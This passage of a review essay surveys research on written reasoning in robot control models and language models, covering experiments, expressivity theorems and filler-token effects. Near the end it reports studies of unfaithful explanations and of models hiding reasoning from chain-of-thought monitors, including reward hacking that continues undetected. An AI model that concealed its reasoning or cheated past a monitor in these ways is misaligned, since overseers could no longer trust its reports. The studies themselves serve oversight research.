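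Their models have two parts. The backbone, a vision-language model, reads the images and the instruction and can write text. The action module, a second network, produces a short series of movements and gets its information through attention, which lets one position in a sequence draw on the internal vectors at other positions. An attention mask specifies which positions may draw on which.

Each training example is one long sequence. It begins with the context c, which contains the images, the instruction and the robot's state. The reasoning text r comes next, then a copy of the movements in token form, and finally the positions where the action module does its work. The backbone learns to predict the text and the token copy, while the action module learns to produce the movements a. Lu and colleagues trained three versions:

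- In Explicit Reasoning, the action module can attend to c and r, so it learns the distribution π(a | c, r).
- In TacitVLA, it can attend only to c, so it learns π(a | c). The backbone still learns to predict r.
- In No Reasoning, the sequence contains no reasoning text at all.

The first two versions share the same data, sequence, prompts, loss and optimiser. They differ only in the attention mask cell that lets the action module attend to the text, so any difference in their results is due to the text's role as input. On tasks that need no written memory, the difference in results between TacitVLA and No Reasoning is due to the text's role as a training target.

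When Explicit Reasoning is running, it generates the reasoning text r from the input c. The text can't contain any information about the world that isn't in c, so it can only add further computation for the current movement. This limit is specific to robots that write their own reasoning.

### Results on four benchmarks

RoboMME and RMBench test memory in robot manipulation. LIBERO consists of simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Plus repeats them with changes to things such as the robot's starting position. PhysicalAI-AV is a driving benchmark, with 441 simulated scenes in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The table gives success rates in percent, or the overall score for driving, and the delay between an observation and the resulting movement:

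| Benchmark | No Reasoning | TacitVLA | Explicit Reasoning | Delay, TacitVLA | Delay, Explicit Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, trained on four counting tasks | 79.0 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 127 ms | 220 ms |
| RoboMME, trained on all 16 tasks | 46.5 | 48.1 | 45.8 | – | – |
| RMBench, four tasks | 60.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 169–171 ms | 236–294 ms |
| LIBERO | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 147 ms | 495 ms |
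| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 147 ms | 495 ms |
| PhysicalAI-AV | 46.4 | 52.5 | 52.3 | 127 ms | 269 ms |

TacitVLA does about as well as Explicit Reasoning in every setting, and usually better than No Reasoning. On LIBERO-Plus and in driving it writes no text while working, so its gains of five or six points must come from what the backbone learned from the texts. In one LIBERO text, the stove is off, its knob is within reach, and the robot has to turn the stove on before moving a pot. The driving texts give reasons for actions, such as looking for a gap in the next lane because the car ahead is slower. To predict such sentences, the backbone has to represent the knob or the gap in its vectors, which the action module can then use directly.

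A LIBERO robot carries out five movements in 250 milliseconds before it needs new ones. TacitVLA produces the next movements within that time, but Explicit Reasoning takes 495 milliseconds, so the robot would have to pause.

The driving results give one hint that reading the text still matters. Explicit Reasoning caused a collision in 5.5% of runs, against 6.7% for TacitVLA and 6.9% for No Reasoning, and it drove 1.01 kilometres per infraction, against 0.87 for the other two. Its leads over TacitVLA on these two measures are larger than the standard deviation between runs, though they don't show in the overall score. But each scene was run only three times, and TacitVLA had slightly fewer collisions when those that weren't the car's fault are included (15.6% against 16.9%).

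### What the robot writes down for later

On RMBench and the counting tasks of RoboMME, the text also serves as a record. The system adds each subtask the model writes to a list, which Lu and colleagues call a ledger, and all later decisions can use it. TacitVLA's action module has access to all the earlier lines, but not to the one the backbone is about to write.

The ledger makes the greatest difference on an RMBench task called Press Button, where the robot must press a button a certain number of times but the scene doesn't show how many presses it has made. The success rate was 7.7% for No Reasoning, 74.3% for TacitVLA and 73.3% for Explicit Reasoning.

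No Reasoning has neither the ledger nor the training on text, so the gap reflects both. But on the other three RMBench tasks, the three versions scored within about a point of one another, which suggests that training on the text contributed little here and that the ledger explains nearly all of the gap. The two versions with a ledger kept it correct in 99.7% of episodes, so most of their remaining failures must have had another cause, such as clumsy movement.

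TacitVLA avoids the usual delay by writing each entry while the robot is already moving. If T_action is the time needed to compute the movement, T_reason the time needed to write the entry, and T_exec the time the robot takes to carry out the movement, then

delay = T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

In the counting tasks, computing the movement takes 127 milliseconds, writing the entry takes 93 and the movement itself takes 800. The robot writes the entry while it moves, so the delay is 127 milliseconds. Explicit Reasoning writes the entry before moving, so its delay is 127 + 93 = 220 milliseconds. Writing during the movement avoids the extra delay only if the entry is short enough to finish before the movement ends.

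This is good evidence that a written record helps when the camera can't show what has happened. It is weaker evidence for language in particular, since a simple counter could also record button presses. On the RoboMME counting tasks, all three versions had a memory of up to 32 earlier camera frames, and the No Reasoning version reached 79% with that alone. The ledger and the training on text together added 8 to 11 points.

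### Ways of training on the text

A year earlier, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) had found in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* that robots could keep much of the benefit of embodied chain of thought without writing out their reasoning. They designed a training recipe to test each of three possible explanations for the benefit. Predicting the text might improve the network's internal vectors, the text might make the task easier to learn by splitting it into steps, or the extra tokens might help simply by allowing more computation. They called the successful recipes ECoT-Lite.

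To test whether the text helped by giving the model more computation, researchers replaced it with a similar number of meaningless tokens. In the LIBERO simulator, this lowered success by 3.8 points on average compared with a model without text. The benefit of the text therefore did not come from extra computation, at least in this small model with one billion parameters.

The other recipes all improved on the model without text. Training on actions with the text supplied as context, but never as something to predict, added 2.9 points. Training on a mixture of text prediction and action prediction as separate tasks added only 1.9. Training on text first and actions afterwards added 5.4. The best recipe put text and actions in one sequence, as in ordinary embodied chain of thought, but randomly left the text out of some training examples. That model reached 89.4% on the standard set of 90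 LIBERO tasks without generating any text, close to the 90.8% of a model that generated the full text every time.

Chen and colleagues think the mixed recipe did badly because the network can learn to write about objects and to choose movements with largely separate weights. By the time it has useful vectors for writing, it may already have learned a poor way of choosing movements, and nothing forces it to switch. If they are right, training on text improves the actions only when they come to depend on the same vectors as the writing.

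In Chen and colleagues' real-robot tests on Bridge, the collection that Zawalski and colleagues had used, full embodied chain of thought did best. The model trained with some texts left out also did better when it wrote before acting. Without the text, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network can absorb LIBERO's texts completely because they vary so little, whereas Bridge is too varied for that. However, Lu and colleagues set out to avoid comparing one trained model with its text on and off, and they did not test their own design on Bridge. Writing before acting may still help on more varied tasks.

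Robots can also learn from reasoning text without learning to predict it. In *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues had Gemini explain the purpose of each phase of a human demonstration, such as gripping or rotating a bottle. A separate language model turned each explanation into a vector. Training made the robot's internal vectors for each phase more similar to the vector of the matching explanation. Afterwards, the robot ran without the explanations or either language model, much like the image classifiers that learned from captions and then worked without them.

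| Use of the explanations (adjusting a bottle) | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| Given to the model as input | 71 |
| Predicted as tokens | 74 |
| Matched, one vector for the whole episode | 85 |
| Matched, one vector for each phase | 90 |
| Matched, but to the bare instruction instead | 58 |

With 100 attempts per row, differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance. The gap between 79% and 90% is more convincing, and the 58% result shows that the content of the text matters. Matching by phase also raised scores on two tasks that had no explanations in training, from 45% to 54% and from 20% to 26%. The low score for predicting tokens is hard to reconcile with TacitVLA, whose backbone learned by predicting tokens. The two projects used different networks, and Li and colleagues tested this variant on only one task.

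### Replacing the text

From TacitVLA's results, it would be easy to conclude that robots pay little attention to the text they write. An experiment by Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, shows that this is wrong for at least one model. DeepThinkVLA writes a few sentences about the scene and the next movement, produces ten small movements, and repeats. (Lu and colleagues took their LIBERO training texts from the same project.)

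Trinh and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks that all take place in one scene. The image is compatible with every task, so only words show which one the robot should do. A program swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the model's reasoning text, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Success always means completing the original task, and each row stands for 600 episodes:

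| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model as usual | 97.3 |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5 |
| Names swapped | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5 |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

For the last row, the program first shows the model the current image with the correct instruction and saves only the text the model writes. It then shows the model the same image with the wrong instruction and the saved text, and lets it choose the movements. The correct instruction can therefore affect the movements only through the saved text.

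Supplying the correct text raised the success rate by 47.8 points, from 11.5% to 59.3%. Success improved on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The movements therefore depend causally on what the text names. If the text had only restated what the image already determined, replacing it would have changed nothing.

But success was still 38.0 points below normal, and Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points before they ran the test. The wrong instruction may influence the movements directly, without passing through the text. The model may also handle two conflicting texts badly, or the method of inserting the text, which duplicates some formatting marks, may itself reduce success. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how much of the recovery came from adding correct text and how much from removing wrong text, because there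 was no run without text. All the tests were in simulation and used a single model.

Zawalski and colleagues had seen something similar when people corrected a real robot. On their hardest tasks, the robot succeeded 32% of the time without help and 80% of the time when a person could interrupt once per attempt. The person would make a remark, for instance that the screwdriver was in the back right corner, and ChatGPT would revise the robot's reasoning text to fit.

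A study by researchers at the carmaker Li Auto found both effects, strong dependence on the text and better performance without it. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. (The score is F1, which counts both false alarms and misses.) They then trained models to decide first and explain afterwards. With v for the images, r for the reasoning and d for the decision, and leaving out the instruction, the two orders are

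think, then act: p(r | v) · p(d | r, v)

decide, then explain: p(d | v) · p(r | d, v)

Deciding first worked better than reasoning first or writing no reasoning at all, in both driving and robot manipulation. Reasoning first helped weaker models but was neutral or harmful for stronger ones, probably because a model that can already choose well from the image gains little from its own text, while errors in that text can still worsen its choices. Lin and colleagues caution that their two kinds of model differ in training as well as in the order of writing. TacitVLA is a cleaner test because it changes only one cell of a mask. It found no such harm, as the two versions had about the same success rates and differed mainly in delay.

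### When a plan is redundant

The results of Lu and of Trinh are compatible because the texts in their experiments contained different information. The model compared with TacitVLA generated its text from the same images and instruction that the action module received. Trinh and colleagues inserted a text that named the right goal when the rest of the input omitted the goal or gave a wrong one. The person who pointed out the screwdriver also added information the robot had missed.

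Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, propose a general rule, which they call the redundancy principle. An explicit plan should affect behaviour only when it carries information about the decision that the observation doesn't already determine. They measure redundancy as

R = 1 − H(y | c) / ln m

Here y is the decision, such as which object to pick up, and m is the number of options, which the formula assumes are equally common overall. The context c is the information available to the action module, including the instruction. To estimate H(y | c), they train a simple predictor to guess y from c and measure its average error on new cases, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer.

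With two possible targets, ln m = ln 2 = 0.693. If the context contains no clue, the best predictor gives each target a probability of ½, so H = 0.693 and R = 0. If the predictor always gives one target 90% and is right nine times out of ten, then

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

R = 1 − 0.325 / 0.693 = 0.53

If it is always certain and right, H = 0 and R = 1, and a plan can add nothing. Being right nine times out of ten gives a score only about halfway up the scale.

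Nobody has published R for the experiments of Lu or Trinh, but its rough size is easy to infer. On LIBERO with a correct instruction, the context nearly determines the decision, so the model's reading of its own text is redundant. On Press Button, the current image doesn't show the count, so the model needs the ledger. In LIBERO-Goal, the image is consistent with ten tasks. Trinh and colleagues also measured the effect of swapping names only in the reasoning text on all four sets of LIBERO tasks. The swap lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, in an earlier version of the test environment, and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three sets, where the scene narrows the choice.

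Cercola and colleagues tested the principle more directly by changing only the redundancy. Their plans were short vectors rather than sentences, and they fed them to the controller π0.5 with a generic instruction that did not name a target. In the original LIBERO demonstrations, the scene partly predicted which of two bowls the robot would take (R = 0.47). They replaced these with pairs of demonstrations in which the robot took one bowl and then the other in the same scene, reducing R to 0. They then trained the controller on each set and told it to take each bowl in turn.

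| Training demonstrations | R | Took first bowl when the plan specified it | Took second bowl when the plan specified it | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 89.7% | 29.4% | 0.19 |
| Paired | 0.00 | 97.4% | 67.2% | 0.65 |

The steering effect is how much the plan changes the robot's chance of taking a given bowl, counting only attempts where it grasped one. With the original demonstrations, the robot took the first bowl 89.7% of the time when the plan specified it and 70.6% of the time when the plan specified the other one, a difference of 0.19. The robot had mostly learned to take the usual bowl. Mixtures of the two sets of demonstrations produced intermediate effects, and the steering effect increased at every step as R decreased.

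Whether a robot learns to use a plan depends on how redundant the plans are in its training data. If they are redundant in training, the robot may keep ignoring them in situations where they aren't.

A plan that is redundant at the start of a task can also become useful partway through. In another test, the target disappeared from the camera image while the robot was working. Keeping the earlier plan improved success by up to 28 points over the same system without a plan, and also worked much better than making a new plan from the incomplete image. The advantage vanished when the target disappeared late. The ledger provided the same kind of advantage, but it used written entries, whereas this plan was a vector.

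The principle has had only a few tests, all in simulation and mostly on tasks that Cercola and colleagues built to be ambiguous. None of the four effect sizes they predicted in advance for LIBERO matched the results. Adding a plan also made the robot worse at grasping, by about 27 percentage points even when R was 0, so an informative plan can still not be worth adding. The value of R depends heavily on how it is measured. The same kind of predictor gave an R of 0.47 for the original demonstrations in the main test but 0.06 in the test with mixtures, which used fewer tasks and only one record per episode. R is therefore more useful for ranking datasets than as an absolute measure.

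### A vector plan against a command in words

Cercola and colleagues also asked which kind of command a robot follows better. They used a task with two cubes and trained one controller to accept commands in several forms, of which only one was active at a time. They repeated the training three times. The steering effect here is again the difference between commanding one cube and commanding the other:

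| Form of the command | Steering effect | Grasped a cube, % |
|---|---|---|
| Plan vector | +0.54 | 33 |
| Choice made by an embodied chain-of-thought model | +0.02 | 50 |
| Instruction in the controller's own text input | +0.18 | 13 |
| Sentence turned into a vector | −0.03 | 6 |

The main comparison is between the first two rows. The robot with the language model grasped cubes more often, so it didn't lack skill, but its choice of cube was almost unrelated to the command. When the plan vector conflicted with the language command, the robot followed the plan vector in all 240 attempts.

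These results are weaker evidence against language than they seem, because the comparison is uneven. In this task the plan is three numbers, and the commanded cube is explicit in them. A sentence has to pass through a network that connects its words to one of two cubes, and any error there counts against language. The controller learned that connection from a small data set, on a task where its unmodified base model, π0, grasped a cube in only 5 of 48 attempts. The sentence vector can't be judged, because the robot given it hardly ever grasped anything and so couldn't show a preference for either cube. The plain instruction did have some effect, with results clearly above zero in two of the three repetitions.

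What the experiment does show is that a controller may follow a few relevant numbers far better than a sentence with the same meaning, if it has had little practice with the sentence. That agrees with the pixel coordinates in embodied chain of thought, which seem to have helped more than the written subtasks. (Some vision-language-action models do all their intermediate reasoning in vectors.)

### Instructions that a robot encodes but does not follow

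A robot can fail to follow an instruction even when its network has encoded the meaning. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four recent robot models, including π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They put each robot in a familiar scene and named a different object from the usual one, also visible and within reach.

| Test | Went for the object named | Went for the usual object |
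|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, four models | 0.5–13.0% | 86.5–98.3% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With their normal instructions, all four models succeed on at least 98% of the LIBERO-Object tasks. This is evidently a weak test of whether they follow instructions, since a robot can complete every task by recognising the scene and doing what it usually does there.

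The models did respond to language, however. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues also trained simple predictors to read the models' internal vectors. These could identify the newly named object with high accuracy, but this information didn't control the choice of object. The instruction's words contributed little to the movements compared with the image, and in some cases the network's attention for the new object's name stayed on the old object.

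The redundancy principle offers a good explanation. LIBERO-Object has ten tasks in ten scenes, so during training the scene alone identifies the target, and the network can fit the demonstrations without learning to use the name. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, and the random sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. Demonstrations that pair one scene with several instructions should help, much as paired demonstrations made Cercola and colleagues' robot follow its plan.

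The same gap could exist between a robot's reasoning text and its movements. Zawalski and colleagues found that the two usually agreed. Their robot once reached for a hammer, for example, because it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver in its text. But they also warned that a model can write one plan and carry out another. A robot that had learned to rely on the scene might write the correct name and still reach for the usual object. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments varied only the instruction. This possible gap is also a reason for caution about using text as a training target, because teaching a network to represent a fact doesn't guarantee that its movements will depend on it. Chen and colleagues' weak result from learning text and actions as separate tasks may be an example.

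## Written steps as computation and memory in language models

Language models often do much better at mathematics and logic when they write out steps first. The steps add no information, since an arithmetic question, for example, already determines its answer. The robots' descriptions of their own camera images also added no information, and many of the robots did just as well without reading them. The main theoretical explanation for the models' improvement is that some answers need more operations in sequence than the network can perform before it writes a token.

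Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and processes it through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the vector at one position takes in information from earlier positions through attention and then goes through further calculation. Layer 5 can use layer 4's results from the current and earlier positions, but it can't use layer 6's results. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layers of computation in sequence before it produces the first token of its answer. A longer question adds more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

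A written token changes this because it enters at the first layer, which can then use a result that took all 60 layers to compute, as long as the result fits into a few tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero.

### Tracking three cups

Suppose red, green and blue cups stand in a row in that order (RGB), and the task is to find their order after five listed swaps.

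| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | GRB |
| 2 and 3 | GBR |
| 1 and 3 | RBG |
| 1 and 2 | BRG |
| 2 and 3 | BGR |

If the model writes down the order after every swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and one swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 steps, and the last step is no harder than the first.

A model that has to answer immediately can't go through a long list one swap at a time, because it would run out of layers, but it can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel. The first two swaps in the table, for example, have the same effect as moving the first cup to the end. Each later round combines the previous round's results in pairs. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list.

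With three cups, there is a shortcut. The orders RGB, GBR and BRG are rotations of one another, the other three orders are their mirror images, and every swap moves the row from one group to the other. The group therefore depends on whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and a second running count gives the rotation. Transformers can do this kind of counting in parallel. No such shortcut is known for five objects, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that none exists. Li and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture is right, transformers of fixed depth can solve the five-object version for lists of any length only by writing steps.

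They also trained small transformers on it. One version learned only from questions and final answers. A second also learned to predict the running order at each position, but did not receive the earlier orders as input. Only a third version, which could read the running orders as it went, solved the task well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one number out of five. The robots that did not have to read their own text presumably needed little sequential computation to choose each movement.

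### How much each extra step adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask what a transformer can solve if it may write t(n) tokens before answering a question of length n. They compare it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

Here TIME(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, and CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve with about t(n) written tokens. The left side means that one token is enough to simulate one step of the machine, and the right side limits which problems a transformer can solve with that many tokens.

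| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, explained below |
| About log n | Hardly more, and no concrete problem is known where this helps |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups |
| About n² | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

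TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of simple gates, including gates that take a majority vote. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without written steps inside this class. Some entries in the table, including the advantage of n tokens over none, depend on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

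Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using circuits. In their proof, each written token is the output of one gate, either true or false, and the transformer looks up the earlier outputs it needs to compute each new one. A transformer that writes T tokens can therefore compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Their definition allows different weights for each input length, which makes the result somewhat less realistic.

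In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the benefit never runs out. For reasonable budgets r(n) of at least n tokens, and for any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

There are problems that a transformer can solve with n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. Earlier theorems showed such a gap only when the larger budget was the ninth power of the smaller. Le and colleagues prove the sharper result by contradiction. They suppose that a slightly larger budget lets a transformer solve no new problems. By padding the input with a meaningless symbol, they show that the next slight increase would then add nothing either. Repeating this step eventually contradicts the earlier theorems.

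These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, and they use idealised forms of attention. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a large model may well handle a dozen swaps without writing out the steps.

None of the proofs requires the steps to be written in English. For example, three cups have six possible orders, and the model could write each order as an arbitrary symbol. Each order needs a different symbol so that the model can read the current order from it at the next step, which it couldn't do from a row of identical dots.

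### Dots in place of steps

Identical dots can still help in another way. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a small transformer lists of short digit strings and asked whether any three strings add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do. The model reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots between question and answer, but did much worse on long lists without the dots, even after five times as many training steps.

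The dots work because each one has its own vectors in every layer. One dot's position can add the first and second strings while another adds the first and third. In the next layer, each position checks whether some other string completes its sum, and the answer position collects the results. The dots add parallel work but no depth. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with even a polynomial number of dots stays inside TC⁰, so the dots would not help it follow five cups through an arbitrarily long shuffle.

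This skill was hard to learn. The training data had to include written sums of pairs, laid out so that all could be computed at once. The model didn't learn to use the dots effectively from more natural written examples, in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots, but some newer models benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) added dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between question and answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72%. They also cite Greenblatt's result that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. However, Qwen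 3 480B, another very large model, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues applied the model's output step to vectors from its middle layers at the dots, which shows what word or number each vector would produce. When the model had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. They then copied the vectors at the dots from one question into another. On the Mozart type of question with 100 dots, this made the model give the first question's answer 13% of the time, and it generally made that answer much more likely. The answer therefore depends on vectors whose contents can't be read from the dots.

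The computation also looks different from written reasoning. With dots, the intermediate values of the equations appear in the same order of layers as when the model answers at once, only spread over more positions. When the model writes its steps, each value appears just before the token that states it. That is roughly what the theory predicts. The dots give one pass more room, while written values allow another pass to start from them. (With access to the vectors, an automatic method recovered the hidden values in 82–94% of cases, so the dots hide the work only from someone who reads the text alone.)

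### Steps that belong to another problem

Researchers can also train a model on steps that are wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30×30 grid. Before the path, each training example contained a search algorithm's record of the squares it considered and their estimated costs. In a second data set, they shuffled these records among the mazes, so that every record described the wrong maze but the path was still right.

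Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Models trained with correct records solved 79.9%, and models trained with shuffled records solved 83.3%, although none of the records this last group wrote fitted the maze. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the last two groups, to 89.6% with correct records and 99.5% with shuffled ones. In models trained with correct records on cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the share of such mazes solved from 56% to 89%, but the share of those solutions with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%.

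Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a consistent pattern in the records, rather than their meaning, improves accuracy. As they shuffled a larger share of the records, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share approached 100%. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) use these results to argue against reading such text as a model's thoughts.

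I​n school mathematics, the result is quite different. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, who include some of the maze researchers, used artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. Their models trained on problems with up to 15 operations:

| Steps in the training data | Accuracy up to 15 operations, % | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
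| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. Steps from another problem were slightly worse than no steps, and on long problems both were nearly useless. The model can solve short problems in its layers, but it seems to need the running values written out for long ones.

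One possible explanation for the difference, which neither group tested, is that the maze records worked like dots. They often ran to thousands of tokens, which would give the model a lot of room for parallel work on the real maze. The irrelevant steps in the mathematics problems were much shorter, and a long chain of dependent sums is poorly suited to parallel work.

No trace from the models in the scrambled rows passed the checker, but this overstates the damage because the checker rejects a whole trace for one fault. An invalid trace can still contain most of the information needed for the next step. With 10% of the sentences scrambled, about four fifths of the tokens were intact, and the scrambled block still contained the right names and numbers.

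The model trained only on correct steps produced a more worrying result. Its correct answers came with an invalid trace 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. In about half of these cases, the algebra was correct and the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. So someone who has checked the reasoning on familiar problems can't assume that it is equally sound on harder ones. These models were very small, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge, and both groups used rigid formats very different from the English of a large model.

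### Reasoning in two languages at once

Large models can develop their own writing habits if training rewards only the result. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for reaching a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew much longer, but was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

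For the released model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how restricting another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to a single language affected its accuracy. When they gave it problems in Chinese, it switched languages in 77% of its answers. Blocking all English words lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Switching to English usually helped the model, but on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, it did better when it had to stay in Chinese.

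Some switches to English have an obvious purpose. For example, "undefined" is a single token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. Others look like artifacts of training, such as "Final Answer" at the end of a Chinese solution. Blocking English removes both kinds and also forces the model to write in a way it wasn't trained to, so the 5.6 points may overstate the benefit of mixing languages.

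Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. The scripts in the reasoning also matched those that dominated the models' internal vectors. Written steps probably work best in the language that a model has learned to use best for that kind of problem, which often isn't the language of the question.

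As with semantic drift between an instructor and an executor, a reward for results does nothing to keep the text readable. But the change is milder here, since the words in Li and colleagues' examples keep their ordinary meanings and a bilingual reader can follow the text.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Even fluent English reasoning may leave out what decided the answer. Brauer and colleagues review several studies of such omissions. Turpin and colleagues put a biasing feature into the example questions in a prompt, and the models wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar rationalisations on ordinary comparison questions with no planted bias. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints. When the models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time in many settings, though much more often in some.

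The models may still have used their written steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be an important part of the process that leads to an answer without faithfully explaining that process. In the cups example, the model needs the line "GBR" for the next step, but the line doesn't show how the model worked it out, and it would be equally useful if the model had copied it from a hint.

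The text should therefore reveal more when more of the work has to go through it. If a task needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can provide in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues found that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor unless they get significant help. Using a planted hint doesn't require written reasoning, because a model can copy the answer in one pass and then write whatever explanation usually goes with it.

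This reassurance has two limits. First, models that benefit from dots can do more without writing than earlier models could, at least on work that they can spread out in parallel. Second, a task can require a model to write something without requiring plain English, since six arbitrary symbols would be enough for the cups. Baker and colleagues found that strong training pressure against a monitor of the reasoning text can lead a model to keep cheating while writing reasoning that the monitor does not flag.

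### The case that reasoning is latent

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argued in April that researchers should stop treating the text as the reasoning. The paper compares three hypotheses:

- Reasoning happens mainly in a sequence of internal states, and the text is a partial and imperfect report of it.
- Reasoning happens mainly in the written steps.
- The gains come mostly from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

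The main evidence for the first hypothesis is that simple predictors can often predict the answer, or whether it will be correct, from a model's internal vectors before it appears in the text. Changing a few internal features can also improve reasoning without any written steps, and some models have learned to reason entirely in vectors. The second hypothesis does best for systems that have to follow the text, such as those that pass a written plan to a solver that must carry it out. Wang cites the theorems about depth and the experiments with dots in support of the third.

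Wang then compared methods of each kind at equal computing cost, on three models:

| Test | Best approach | Lead over the next best, points |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Changing internal states | 1.9 |
| Questions across documents, with a binding written search plan | Written reasoning | 2.3 |
| Competition mathematics | More search or sampling | 3.4 |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

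In school mathematics, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant internal state did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting the state while preserving the text. With the binding search plan, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage. Wang therefore proposes internal states as a default assumption, but accepts that it fails for some tasks.

The title is a stronger claim than this. The leads are small, and the test that most favours internal states uses school problems, many of which may be short enough for a large model to solve mostly in one pass. The vectors also produce the text, so we should expect to find an answer in them before it appears in the text, even if every step depended on the written one before it.

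The best argument against treating the text as a mere report comes from the model's architecture. The computation at a later token can use the internal vectors from earlier positions, but only in a higher layer than the one that produced them. A chain of reasoning carried only by these vectors therefore moves up through the layers, and it must pass through a written token to continue beyond the last one. On long problems, the sequence of internal states that Wang wants to study passes through the text repeatedly, so the text is more than a report. If the model can solve a problem in one pass, the text may well be only a report.

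### Text as an agent's record

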